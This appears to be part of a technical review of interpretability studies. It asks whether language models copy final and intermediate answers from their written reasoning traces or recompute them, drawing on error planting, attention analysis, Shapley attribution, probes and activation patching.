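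*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found a similar effect of position in Qwen2.5-7B. A wrong answer stated at the end of a correct solution misled the model in 59 percent of cases, compared with only 2 percent when the same kind of statement appeared in a header before the question.

The two small models differed when the added sentence gave a subtotal from the trace as the answer (24 in the pen problem). Qwen copied the subtotal 86 percent of the time. Llama copied it only 25 percent of the time and gave the right answer in nearly all other cases, so it seems to distinguish a number that already has another role in the solution from a new one.

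### Why Gemma seems to resist

Gemma copied an added wrong answer only 12 to 19 percent of the time across 196 problems that it answered normally from a prefilled trace. Liu calls Gemma selective, meaning it tends to reject a number that doesn't fit.

Gemma did copy the wrong number when the right answer was no longer in the text. With correct steps and a wrong last number, it gave the wrong number 57.4 percent of the time and the right one only 1 percent. That is close to the highest rate of copying that could be expected, because even with unedited traces Gemma gave the right answer in only about 60 percent of cases. It apparently used the better of two written numbers when both were available, but did not compute a replacement when the only written number was wrong.

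The figure of about 60 percent needs some caution, because an appendix to Liu's paper gives 99.7 percent for the same measurement.

### Switching off attention heads

Liu also looked for the attention heads that carry the answer to the end of the trace. For each head, Liu measured how much the last token before the answer attended to the tokens of the right answer. Liu then set the output of the highest-ranked heads to zero and tested the model on other problems.

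In Llama, switching off five of its 512 heads lowered accuracy from 99 to 79 percent, while switching off five random heads did not change accuracy. In 14 of the 21 failures, the model's answer was two or three times as large as the correct one. Liu interprets these as failed attempts to calculate a number that the model could no longer copy.

Copying seems to depend on more heads in Qwen than in Gemma. Switching off Qwen's top five heads had no effect, but accuracy fell to 67.5 percent with 15 off and to 22 percent with 20 off. In Gemma, a single head accounted for a drop of 19.4 percentage points.

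Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to copying, because later layers don't normally receive such a value. A gentler method replaces the output with its average over other texts. This reduced the effect of the single Gemma head to half a point and the largest drop in Llama to 6.5 points. Replacing 20 heads still caused drops of 33.5 points in Qwen and 52 in Gemma. The readout evidently depends on a limited group of heads in Qwen and Gemma, but the evidence for a small, well-defined set in Llama is weaker than the first test suggests.

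### Larger models

Liu repeated the main tests with two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both still depended heavily on having the right answer in the trace. Keeping it there when the other numbers were wrong raised Qwen's accuracy by 94 percentage points and Llama's by about 80. But Qwen copied an added wrong answer only 9.5 percent of the time, and Llama between 4.5 and 31.7 percent. Correct steps added 19.6 points for Llama, compared with almost nothing for the version with 1 billion parameters.

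Garcia's results for models of this size are very different. Garcia took correct GSM8K solutions, replaced the line that states the final answer with a wrong one, and recorded how often models gave that wrong answer. Qwen2.5-7B did so 59 percent of the time in one format. In a second format with a stronger wrong ending, it gave the planted answer on all 200 problems, and Mistral-7B did so 98 percent of the time.

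The 100 percent figure depends on Garcia ignoring the minus sign that Qwen often put in front of its answer. With the sign counted, Qwen matched the wrong answer in only 30 percent of cases. Either way, it never gave the right answer, so the ending clearly led it to wrong answers.

Much of the gap between 9.5 percent and Garcia's figures may come from how each study put the wrong answer into the trace. Liu added a wrong statement after the right one, so the model could choose between them. Garcia removed the right statement, so the correct result could appear only in the calculations. If larger models are better at choosing between two stated answers, they would do well on Liu's test but could still fail Garcia's. No experiment has compared the two edits on the same problems.

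The effect shrinks in still larger models, though not evenly. In Garcia's first format, Qwen2.5-14B followed the wrong answer 6 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 1 percent. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, followed it 30 percent of the time. In the second format, the newer Qwen3-14B followed it 48 percent of the time.

Chat training doesn't seem to cause the copying. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 90 percent of the time, more often than the chat version in the same format. Reasoning training didn't clearly reduce it either. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed the wrong answer 98 percent of the time, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one copied Liu's added wrong answers 70.6 percent of the time.

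Chen and Liao's group tested much larger models on their own traces. When they covered every occurrence of the right answer in traces by GPT-OSS-120B, the model's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 91.3 to 73.3 percent. So it could usually find the answer from the other numbers in the trace, though it did better when it could read the answer directly. Adding the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the right answer appeared had no effect.

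That second result doesn't show that the model recomputed anything. The right answer was still in the trace, and 123 was the same unrelated number in every problem, so the model could ignore 123 and copy the right answer. Likewise, the larger model that ignored a single edited final number in Kang and colleagues' addition traces may have had another copy of the right answer to read.

### When the answer is not a number

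If a model reads its answer from the last line, the order of the earlier lines should matter little. Shuffling the steps of GSM8K solutions did leave most of the small models' accuracy intact. Liu predicted that shuffling would do more damage in tasks where no number at the end can serve as the answer, and tested this on two BBH tasks with three answer options each:

| Task | Model | Steps in order | Steps shuffled |
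|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | Qwen | 89.5% | 39.5% |
| Logical deduction | Llama | 43.1% | 9.2% |
| Tracking swapped objects | Qwen | 88.7% | 58.5% |
| Tracking swapped objects | Llama | 71.9% | 35.9% |

Guessing would give 33.3 percent. The prediction held, but the result on the second task has another explanation. If Alice and Bob swap books and then Bob and Claire do, changing the order of the swaps changes who ends up with which book. Shuffling the trace can therefore destroy its information, whereas a sum like 48 + 24 = 72 stays true wherever it appears. Liu also notes that these tasks differ from GSM8K in several ways and doesn't attribute the result to the missing number alone.

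Copying at the readout also occurs when the answer is not a number. Garcia tested 150 questions about everyday situations, whose answers were words or short phrases such as "grateful". Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong final statement 76 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent on arithmetic. Changing the reasoning step just before the answer made no measurable difference.

### What the readout leaves open about the earlier steps

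Liu also had the three small models solve all 500 problems without any edits. Their final answers matched the last number in their traces 96 to 97 percent of the time. Among wrong answers, 90.5 to 95.7 percent still matched. Liu takes this as a sign of copying, arguing that a model that computed its answers would also make errors that matched other numbers in the trace.

But a model that computes a result, writes it down and then reports it would produce the same match. If it miscalculated 48 + 24 as 62, it would write 62 at the end of the trace and give 62 as its answer. Both accounts predict the match, so only the edited traces can distinguish between them.

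The results of those edits do seem to hold for text that a model wrote itself. Liu describes the prefilled traces as human-written in one appendix and as the model's own in another, but Garcia tested directly whether the source matters. Garcia had Qwen2.5-3B generate solutions, then changed the answer line in the 147 correct ones. The model followed the wrong answer in 69 percent of these, compared with 63 percent of solutions it hadn't written, a difference that could be due to chance.

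Neither study shows that models copied the earlier values while writing the trace. A model that copies 72 into its final answer may have calculated it from 48 and 24 one line earlier, and it may have either copied the 24 in that sum or derived it again.

The distinction affects how we should interpret tests that plant errors in different parts of a trace. In Garcia's experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, errors in the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when that part included the answer line, but by only 4 points when the answer line was removed. The larger drop occurred mainly because the model copied the answer already written there, so it isn't evidence that the last steps did most of the reasoning. The 4 points may be an underestimate, though, because some edits swapped operators, which can leave the correct result in place.

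Garcia also stopped Qwen2.5-3B at different points while it was writing its own solutions and asked for the answer immediately. It was right 1.5 percent of the time before the first step, 14 percent after the second and 27 percent after the third, compared with 56 percent when it could finish. The model usually needed its steps to reach the answer, but these results don't show whether it copied each subtotal or recomputed some of them.

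## Which earlier tokens do attention and attribution point to?

Attention weights show which earlier tokens a model could have taken a number from, but not whether that number affected the output. Attribution methods estimate that effect. They can also compare many possible sources of the same result, which planting a single error cannot do.

### What an attention weight measures

An attention weight determines how much a head takes in from the vector at one position. If a head gives "644" a weight of 0.6 when the model writes 647 after "644 + 3 =", copying is only one possible explanation.

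The vector may be too small to matter. By the middle layers, the vector at "644" can also include information about 604 and 40, so the head may be collecting the inputs for a recomputation. Even if the head passes on 644, later layers may not use it.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with how much small changes to each input affected the output. They also found very different attention patterns that led to the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objects that Jain and Wallace changed the weights independently of the network that computes them, so a real network might never produce the alternative patterns.

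Removing tokens is a more direct test. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments in which removing highly attended tokens often had little effect, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes caused the model to fail. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a network trained on a number theory problem. Patching the input at position 31 affected the output most, although that position received almost no attention. Position 11 was one of the two most attended positions but was not among the ten with the largest effects.

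*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) combines attention with a causal test. For each token, it averages this product over many examples:

score = effect of patching the head × attention weight on the token × size of the token's vector

This gives a low score to tokens with small vectors and to heads that don't affect the output. But the effect is measured for the whole head. If the head attends to both "644" and "604", the score splits that effect between them according to their attention weights and vector sizes, which doesn't show which one mattered.

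### Gao's edits to single numbers

Gao's 2023 study began with planted errors and turned to attribution because single edits can be misleading. Gao had OpenAI's models solve GSM8K problems in writing, chose a random number in each correct solution, and replaced it with a random number at most 3 higher or lower. The model then rewrote everything after the edit. Each setting used 100 problems:

| Model | Problems solved before the edit | Share of those still solved after it |
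|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 33% |
| GPT-4 base version, with two worked examples | 73% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 68% |

The more capable models recovered from the edits more often. GPT-4 still succeeded 65 percent of the time on problems that it could solve only with a trace, so it wasn't answering from the question alone in one step.

The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may overstate how much more GPT-3.5 relied on the planted numbers. Gao counted every wrong answer as a propagated error, but GPT-3.5, the weaker model, would sometimes fail on a second attempt even without an edit. Some of the edited numbers may also have come from the question, where the model could read them again.

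Repeated values cause a different problem, because testing each copy separately can suggest that none of them matters. Suppose 644 appears three times in a trace and the model uses whichever value is most common. If a researcher changes one copy, 644 is still the most common value and the output stays the same, even though it depends entirely on the three copies together.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

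To deal with this, Gao used the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. Here the earlier numbers take the place of the people, and the gain is the increase in the log probability of the model's next number.

Let N be the set of n earlier numbers and v(S) the log probability when only the numbers in S are visible. The Shapley value of number i is

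φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S in N that do not contain i

This method starts with every number hidden and reveals them one at a time in a random order. It records how much v changes when number i appears, then averages that change over all possible orders.

For the three copies of 644, let v be 1 if at least two are visible and 0 otherwise. The calculation for any one copy is:

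| Other copies already visible | Sets of this kind | Weight of each set | Change in v | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Two | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Each copy gets a third of the credit. Editing one copy tests only the case in the last row, where the other two copies are visible and the edited one makes no difference.

The equal shares don't show how the model combines the copies. Each copy would get a third if one visible copy were enough, and also if the model needed all three.

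Shapley values can also give credit to a calculation that the model did not perform, because they include what a number would contribute if other numbers were hidden. Suppose a model copies 644 whenever that number is visible, and adds 604 and 40 only when 644 is hidden. On the unedited text the model only copies, but 644 gets two thirds of the credit, and 604 and 40 get a sixth each.

Gao replaced numbers with underscores to hide them, set negative values to zero and scaled the rest to add up to 1. In one GPT-4 trace, the numbers 23 and 20 seemed to come from earlier copies, while the result of 23 − 20 depended heavily on the two numbers just before it. Elsewhere, the 9 in "3 + 6 = 9" seemed to depend more on an earlier 3 than on the copy of it in the sum.

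The credit was also more spread out in more capable models. Gao measured the spread as entropy, which was 0.80 for text-davinci-001, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4. This is the same spread as splitting the credit equally among about 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 numbers. But these values come from a single example, and the spread could come from several copies of one value or from a mixture of copying and recomputation.

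An exact calculation has to cover every subset of the numbers, over a million for 20 numbers. Gao therefore left out the words and studied only the numbers. *SalaMAnder* (2025), which studies worked examples in prompts, reduces the computation by treating each mathematical expression as one unit and sampling the subsets at random.

Gao notes that text full of underscores is unlike the models' usual input, so they may process it differently. Hiding a number can also change where the heads attend, unless the researcher freezes the attention pattern. The Shapley value adds up the resulting changes in the output and may not match how information flows inside the network.

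### Attention from the reply to the trace

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the replies of three R1 models attend to the trace. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the study used 100 solutions per model from MATH500.

Tokens in the reply attended most to the reply itself, substantially to the trace, and relatively little to the question. The trace is much longer than the question, and some heads in the early layers spread their attention almost evenly, so the trace received a large total simply because it had more tokens. The totals are therefore only weak evidence that the models copied from the trace instead of going back to the question.

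Some heads in the middle layers were more selective. Their attention was on the start of the trace when the reply began and moved forward through the trace as the reply continued. These heads overlapped very little with the model's induction heads, the ones best known for copying text. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve what came after it.

One failed solution shows that a head can attend to the right number without the model using it. The problem was to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) to the form Ar² + Br + C. The correct answer is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the smallest model wrote "C is 0" and gave 6r² − 4r. Just before the mistake, a middle-layer head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is 0 and can be ignored, and also attended to the correct constant, −24. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model confused the two terms, but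 they didn't test this by changing the remark.

They did use activation patching in a simpler task. One prompt asked whether 5 or 6 was correct for the number of sides of a pentagon, and a matching prompt asked the same about a hexagon. The researchers gave both traces the same kind of closing sentence, then replaced the internal state at the answer in one trace with the state from the other. They measured the effect as

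effect = (patched difference − original difference) ÷ (difference in the other prompt − original difference)

where "difference" means the model's score for 5 minus its score for 6. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model's preference matched the other prompt.

In the paper's main example, patching the number in the trace had an effect of up to about 0.5, which the paper calls highly effective in flipping the answer. But if the original preferences were equally strong in opposite directions, an effect of 0.5 would only make the two answers equally likely. The patched number clearly influenced the reply, but other parts of the text still seem to have supported the original answer.

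The effect was larger when the trace and the reply used the same answer format, which would help induction heads find the number to copy. This is good evidence that the reply copies a stated answer. Because the number was the trace's conclusion, the test gives little evidence about whether models also copy intermediate values. Testing that would require patching the steps of a calculation.

### Orderly reading and correct answers

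Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, measured the forward movement of attention and linked it to correct answers. They studied two R1 models and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each token i in the reply, they calculated the average position of its attention in the trace:

centre(i) = Σ t(j) · a(i, j), summed over all tokens j in the trace

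Here t(j) runs from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end, and the weights a(i, j) are scaled to add up to 1 within the trace. One of their scores is the correlation between this centre and the token's position in the reply. Another measures how closely the two positions match:

diagonal score = 1 − √(average of (centre(i) − position of i in the reply)²)

Three people also judged the attention patterns of 200 randomly chosen GSM8K solutions from the R1 model with 8 billion parameters. They called a pattern orderly if it moved forward and returned to important steps. They agreed on 197 solutions:

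| | Orderly attention | Disorderly attention |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 159 | 12 |
| Wrong answer | 3 | 23 |

In a second sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, 48 of the correct answers and 4 of the wrong ones had orderly attention.

The link is strong, but it doesn't show that orderly attention causes correct answers. A confused trace could lead to both scattered attention and a wrong answer. Forward movement also doesn't distinguish copying from recomputation, because a reply that explains the solution in order will follow the order of the trace whether the model copies each subtotal or calculates it again. The centre can also be misleading, since a token that attends equally to the first and last words of the trace has its centre in the middle, where it may not attend at all.

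Another score, closer to the question of copying, measures how much the key tokens of the reply, such as the final number, attend to correct parts of the trace. But the "correct parts" include the conditions of the problem as well as the intermediate results, so a model that copied 644 and one that started again from 204 and 443 could both score highly.

Chen and colleagues then used the scores to choose examples for steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal states as it writes. This raised accuracy by up to 2.6 points, from 85.8 to 88.4 percent for the R1 model with 8 billion parameters. Without the attention scores, the same kind of steering reached 87.5 percent. When they steered a model only during the reply, accuracy was 86.6 percent, about the same as with a standard method applied throughout (86.7 percent). We can therefore attribute little of the improvement to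 better reading of the trace.

In one GSM8K problem, the model's reply contradicted the result of its thinking trace. Grady has 20 red and 15 blue cubes and gives Gage two fifths of the red and a third of the blue. The problem then says that Gage "had" 10 red and 12 blue cubes. The trace alternated between totals of 22 and 35 cubes and ended on 35, the correct answer. The reply then treated 10 and 12 as Gage's counts after the gift and got the problem wrong. Attention from the reply was scattered across the whole trace. Liu's small models usually copied the last number when they had to answer immediately, but this model could work through the problem again in its reply.

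### Replacing or hiding whole sentences

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) measured how much each sentence in a trace affects what comes later. It used one correct and one wrong trace from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B for each of ten hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

Their first measure is based on resampling. They let the model continue 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it, so that it wrote a new sentence instead. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning and compared the final answers:

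importance = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt were more important than sentences that contained calculations.

A simpler test gave the opposite ranking. When the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and forced an immediate answer, calculations changed the answers most. The two results are compatible because a model can often regenerate a missing calculation. If someone removes "6 × 65,536 = 393,216" from a trace, the model will probably write it again, since the preceding plan requires that result. The sentence then scores low under resampling, even if every later step copies 393,216 from it. The comparison of meanings may also miss single-digit errors, since it relies on general sentence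 similarity.

For the second measure, the researchers did not replace the sentence but blocked all attention to it from later tokens, in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions for the later text changed. This captures only the sentence's direct effect.

The two measures agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling also includes indirect effects. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that blocking attention puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training.

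They applied both measures to a trace in which the model's first answer conflicted with a later calculation. The question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, which would make 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

| Sentence | What the model writes |
|---|---|
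| 8 | Five digits with 4 bits each give 20 bits |
| 12 | It should check whether a leading zero affects the count |
| 13 | It could convert the number to decimal instead |
| 32 | 419,424 + 6 = 419,430 |
| 41 | 18 + 1 = 19 bits |
| 43–44 | The result is now 19, so there is a discrepancy |
| 58–59 | 419,424 + 6 = 419,430, which seems correct |
| 66 | Perhaps leading zeros are not counted |

Resampling showed that the model's chance of reaching 19 had been falling since it began to count the digits, but rose sharply at sentence 13, which introduces the plan to convert the number to decimal. The plan therefore mattered, but sentence 13 contains no result that a later step could copy.

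Blocking attention to sentence 12 strongly affected sentences 43 and 66. Sentence 12 doesn't contain either answer, 19 or 20, so these effects can't come from copying an answer from it. Blocking attention to sentence 32, which contains 419,430, affected the model's decision to check the conversion and its later statement that the conversion was correct. The model apparently used the written result for comparison.

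The model wrote out the whole conversion again and got the same sum, so it could have either recalculated the 419,430 in sentence 58 or copied it from sentence 32. Even a strong link between the two sentences wouldn't show which it did, because the measure averages over all the words in a sentence.

### Comparing the trace with the question

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, include the sentences of the question among the possible sources. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one sentence at a time and measures how the log probability of each later sentence changes. It then fits a linear model:

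log probability ≈ constant + Σ α(s) · [question sentence s is present] + Σ β(k) · [earlier step k is present]

The α values estimate the contribution of the question and the β values that of the trace.

Wei and colleagues compared methods by removing the sentences that each ranked highest and measuring how far the log probability fell. On GSM8K, AttriCoT scored 231 for the Llama-based R1 model, compared with 196 for an adapted version of Bogdan and colleagues' attention blocking. A method that needs less compute and changes attention in only one layer scored 107. The test somewhat favours AttriCoT, because AttriCoT also ranks sentences by removing them and measuring the same log probabilities.

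In four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the question influenced the output most at the beginning. Its influence then declined, but usually rose again between the middle and about four fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models were checking their answers against the question. The rise could also occur if the models were recomputing results from the question, or if a reply began there by restating the problem.

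The standard version of AttriCoT can miss a value that appears more than once, as can Gao's single edits and blocking attention to one sentence. A version that also removes pairs of sentences performed only slightly better in the comparison. A linear model cannot represent the rule that either of two copies is enough.

AttriCoT lets the user choose the units, so a researcher could apply it to single numbers. To test whether 647 depends on the written 644, the researcher would remove all copies of 644 together and measure only the probability of 647. If that probability fell, the model must have been using the written value. If it didn't, the model might have recomputed 644 only because the written value was missing.

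## Can probes and patching reveal a recomputation inside the model?

On short arithmetic problems, patching gives clear evidence that a model uses values it has already written. Recomputation is much harder to detect, because a probe can miss a number that is present in the network, or can itself compute one that the network never did.

### A problem that needs the same number twice

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine open-weight models with 3 to 34 billion parameters short problems in which letters stand for numbers. Their main example is:

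A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?

After three solved examples, the model writes its trace as six short equations in a fixed order:

1. A = 1 + B (from the question)
2. B = 2 + 3 (from the question)
3. B = 5 (the sum)
4. A = 1 + B (from the question again)
5. A = 1 + 5 (with 5 in place of B)
6. A = 6 (the answer)

The letters, digits and signs vary between problems, but every value is a single digit and the equations always come in this order. Eight of the models solved nearly all of these problems, and Llama-3.2-3B solved 93 percent.

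The model has to write the value of B twice. The first time, after "B =", it must add 2 and 3. The second time, after "A = 1 +", it can copy the 5 from B = 5 or add 2 and 3 again.

### When each value becomes readable

Kudo and colleagues first used probes to find out when the internal states begin to contain each value. They trained a separate probe for every token, every layer and every letter. A probe for B takes the internal state h at its token and layer, gives each digit from 0 to 9 a score, and picks the digit with the highest one:

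scores = W · h + c

The researchers fit the probe's W and c on 10,000 problems and test it on 2,000 others. No equation appears in both sets, so the probe can't rely on having memorized that 2 + 3 makes 5. They treat a value as computed from the first token at which the probe for at least one layer is right more than 90 percent of the time.

These are the best probe accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Problem | Value | Operations needed | Before the trace | Within the trace |
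|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

(Another table in the same paper gives 100 percent instead of 97.4.) In the main example, the probe for B passes 90 percent just before the model writes the 5 in B = 5, and the probe for A passes 90 percent in the last equation. Reversing the order of the equations, so that the model reads the easy one first, made little difference. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models have no answer ready when they finish reading the question, and that they compute each value as they write.

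For A, the low probe accuracy before the trace probably reflects guessing. Five of the nine models have exactly the same accuracy, 17.8 percent, as would happen if their probes always chose the most common digit. For B, accuracy ranges from 28.9 percent in Mistral-Nemo to 67.4 percent in Qwen2.5-32B, so the states before the trace clearly contain some information about B.

A figure like 50 percent is harder to interpret. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) reported the same accuracy for B in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, an earlier version of the paper. In one passage they wrote that models work out simple sub-answers while reading the question but don't reuse them, although they concluded overall that the models compute these values only in the trace.

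The near-perfect probe accuracy within the trace does little to distinguish copying from recomputation. Just before the model writes a digit, its internal state has to determine that digit, so a probe should be able to read it. The probe would therefore find the second 5 whether the model copied it or added 2 and 3 again.

The 90 percent threshold also implies that Qwen2.5-7B never represented the answer internally when it had to respond without a trace, even though it was right 77.8 percent of the time. No probe passed the threshold at any token, and the best reached 80.7 percent, for A.

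A value that a probe can read doesn't always determine the output, either. When Llama-3.2-3B made a mistake, a probe had often read the correct digit at an earlier step. In one problem, B was 4, but the model wrote 0. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model may represent computed digits and digits from the question in similar ways and confuse them.

### Swapping states between two problems

To find out which states the model uses, Kudo and colleagues turned to activation patching. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on two problems with different numbers, for example:

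- Source: A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, so B is 6 and A is 7.
- Target: A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3, so B is 4 and A is 6.

They took the internal states at one equation in four neighbouring layers of the source run and put them in the same place in the target run. The text of the target problem stayed the same, and the model produced only the next token. A patch counted as successful if that token was the number from the source problem. They repeated this for every equation and every group of four layers, with 2,000 test problems.

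In terms of the main example, the results were:

| Next number | Patches with a strong effect | Patches with little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 in B = 5 | B = 2 + 3 in the trace | B = 2 + 3 in the question |
| The 5 in A = 1 + 5 | B = 5 in the trace | B = 2 + 3 in the question or the trace |
| The 6 in A = 6 | The last part of the trace | The question |

The middle row compares copying with recomputation. Kudo and colleagues argue that if the model added 2 and 3 again, patching B = 2 + 3 should change its output. The output instead depended on B = 5, so they conclude that the model probably copied the stored result from the trace.

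The strong effect of patching B = 5 is better evidence that the model reuses the written result than the missing effect of patching B = 2 + 3. Patching B = 5 left the correct inputs in both the question and the trace, so the model could have added them again. It usually wrote the number from the other problem instead, so it must have relied on the states at the written result.

The effect may instead be missing because the researchers patched the two copies of B = 2 + 3 separately. If the network could add 2 and 3 from either copy, patching one would leave the other intact. The success rate also counts only the number the model writes, so it would miss a smaller contribution from recomputation.

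Most of the Qwen models showed the same pattern, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B didn't. In the Llama, Yi and Mistral models, patching the question weakly affected the first 5, so these models may use the question as well as the trace when they add 2 and 3. This difference is in how the models first calculate B, and it doesn't show that they calculate B again after writing it.

### How a probe can go wrong

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* challenges the use of probes in this kind of study. Shalev Merin repeated the main experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and tested whether an ordinary probe could read the numbers in the question itself. At the last token of the question, the probe read the first number in B's equation (2 in the example) correctly only 59 percent of the time, so the 90 percent rule would count that number as absent.

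Shalev Merin used minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in only one token, and subtracted each group's average state from the states of its prompts. What remained reflected only the changed digit, and a probe could then read that digit every time.

An ordinary probe has difficulty because changing one digit alters a later state much less than changing the whole question does. More training data helps only up to a point. After training on 45,249 word problems, the best ordinary probe read a copied digit 52 percent of the time in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and at most 29 percent of the time in the other layers tested. With minimal pairs from the same test questions, the figure was 86 percent.

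Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason, because a probe trained to read B may compute 5 itself from information in later states about 2, 3 and the plus sign.

Even if the network has computed a value, that value may have no effect on the output at the place where a probe finds it. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B had to name the capital of the country that a given city is in, without naming the country. From layer 12 onwards, a classifier could identify the country from the state at the prompt's last token 92 to 100 percent of the time. But replacing that entire state with one from a prompt about a city in another country had no effect on the answer through layer 20. Replacing the state at the city's name in layers 4 to 12 changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82 to 84 percent of prompts.

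### A stricter test for a computed value

Shalev Merin developed a protocol that checks whether the model has combined its inputs, whether the result follows the operation in the problem, and whether the model uses that result.

The protocol starts with minimal pairs in which both inputs vary. For B = 2 + 3, the researcher tries every permitted pair of digits and keeps the rest of the problem fixed. Even if the network has only copied the two digits, a linear probe can partly predict their sum by adding up separate information about each one. The researcher calculates the accuracy the probe could reach from copies alone, called the copy ceiling. If the probe does better than this, the network has combined the digits in some way.

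It may still not have added them. A general mixture of the two digits can make their difference readable as well as their sum. The operation swap deals with this by comparing plus problems with matching minus problems. First the researcher removes the effects of the copied inputs from the states. The next step is to measure how much of the remaining variation the sum and the difference each explain:

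D₊ = share for the sum − share for the difference, on plus problems

D₋ = share for the difference − share for the sum, on minus problems

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If the network represents differences more clearly in every problem, D₊ falls and D₋ rises by the same amount, so I does not change. Passing requires that D₊ and D₋ both be positive and that I be at least 30 percent of the average share that the correct combination explains. In 420 simulations of states with general mixing but no computed value, I never exceeded 19 percent of that share.

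One case that passed shows how small the signal can be. Ouro-1.4B is a model that runs its layers up to four times for each token. In one of its problems, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. The model answers without writing the intermediate total of 60. Across many such problems, Shalev Merin found these shares just before the last digit of the answer:

| | Share for the sum | Share for the difference |
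|---|---|---|
| Plus problems | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Minus problems | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Here D₊ is 0.002 and D₋ is 0.007, so I is 0.0045. The correct combination explains 0.007 on average, so the ratio is about 0.64 (0.63 with unrounded values). The result passes, but the combination accounts for less than 1 percent of the remaining variation. The combination could also be the final answer with one input added back, since 47 + 13 is also 60.

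The last part of the protocol is the copy-controlled clamp, a more selective form of patching. It works as follows:

1. Find the part of the internal state that varies with B.
2. Remove anything from this part that overlaps with the copied inputs.
3. Replace what is left with the corresponding part from another problem.
4. Check whether the model now gives the output that the other problem's B would produce.

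A random part of the state serves as a control. The second step, removing the overlap, can change the result greatly. In one version of the two-step task, a clamp that left the overlap in place changed the model's written B in 30 percent of pairs. After Shalev Merin removed the overlap, the clamp changed it in 2 percent. The first result would have suggested that the network had computed B before starting its trace, but most of the effect came from a copied digit.

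### Checking the protocol on a written value

To check that the clamp would have detected a hidden calculation if there had been one, Shalev Merin applied it to a shorter trace, "b = 5, a = 6", in which the model states b and then has to calculate 1 + 5 without writing that step. Clamping just before the model wrote b changed the digit in 61 percent of pairs, while the random control never changed it.

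Applying the clamp at the written 5 also changed the value of a, which the model wrote four tokens later, in 81 percent of pairs. Replacing the entire state at the 5 changed it in 89 to 90 percent.

Shalev Merin treats this as an easy check of the method, because the 5 is the token being tested. It is also good evidence about copying. The equation for b in the question did not change, so a model that derived b again would have kept its original answer. In about nine out of ten pairs, the model instead calculated with the value from the written digit. The remaining tenth could include some recomputation, or patches that failed for other reasons.

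Other parts of the protocol are less reliable. The first version of the operation swap compared probe accuracies and failed at a point where the model was about to write b. Probes there could read the sum, the difference and four arbitrary functions of the two inputs with 99 to 100 percent accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish them. The version that compares shares of variation passed this kind of check in two model families. But in small networks trained from scratch, it also gave a positive result at tokens where the value was readable but unused.

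The clamp can miss the use of a value too. In the small networks, removing the overlap with both inputs left only 26 to 44 percent of the part that encoded the value. The clamp then detected the value's use in three of five networks, although all five used it.

### Was the sub-answer there before the trace?

Shalev Merin then applied the protocol to Kudo and colleagues' problems. Before the trace, an ordinary probe recovered B 64 percent of the time and A 32 percent, somewhat more than in the original study. The network combined the two inputs beyond the copy ceiling. But the operation swap was inconclusive, because the difference between the inputs explained more than their sum even on addition problems.

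The sub-answer may still have been present, because the result was inconclusive in the same way when Shalev Merin tested the swap a few tokens before a value that the model was certainly going to write. The protocol therefore couldn't determine whether the network held B before it began the trace.

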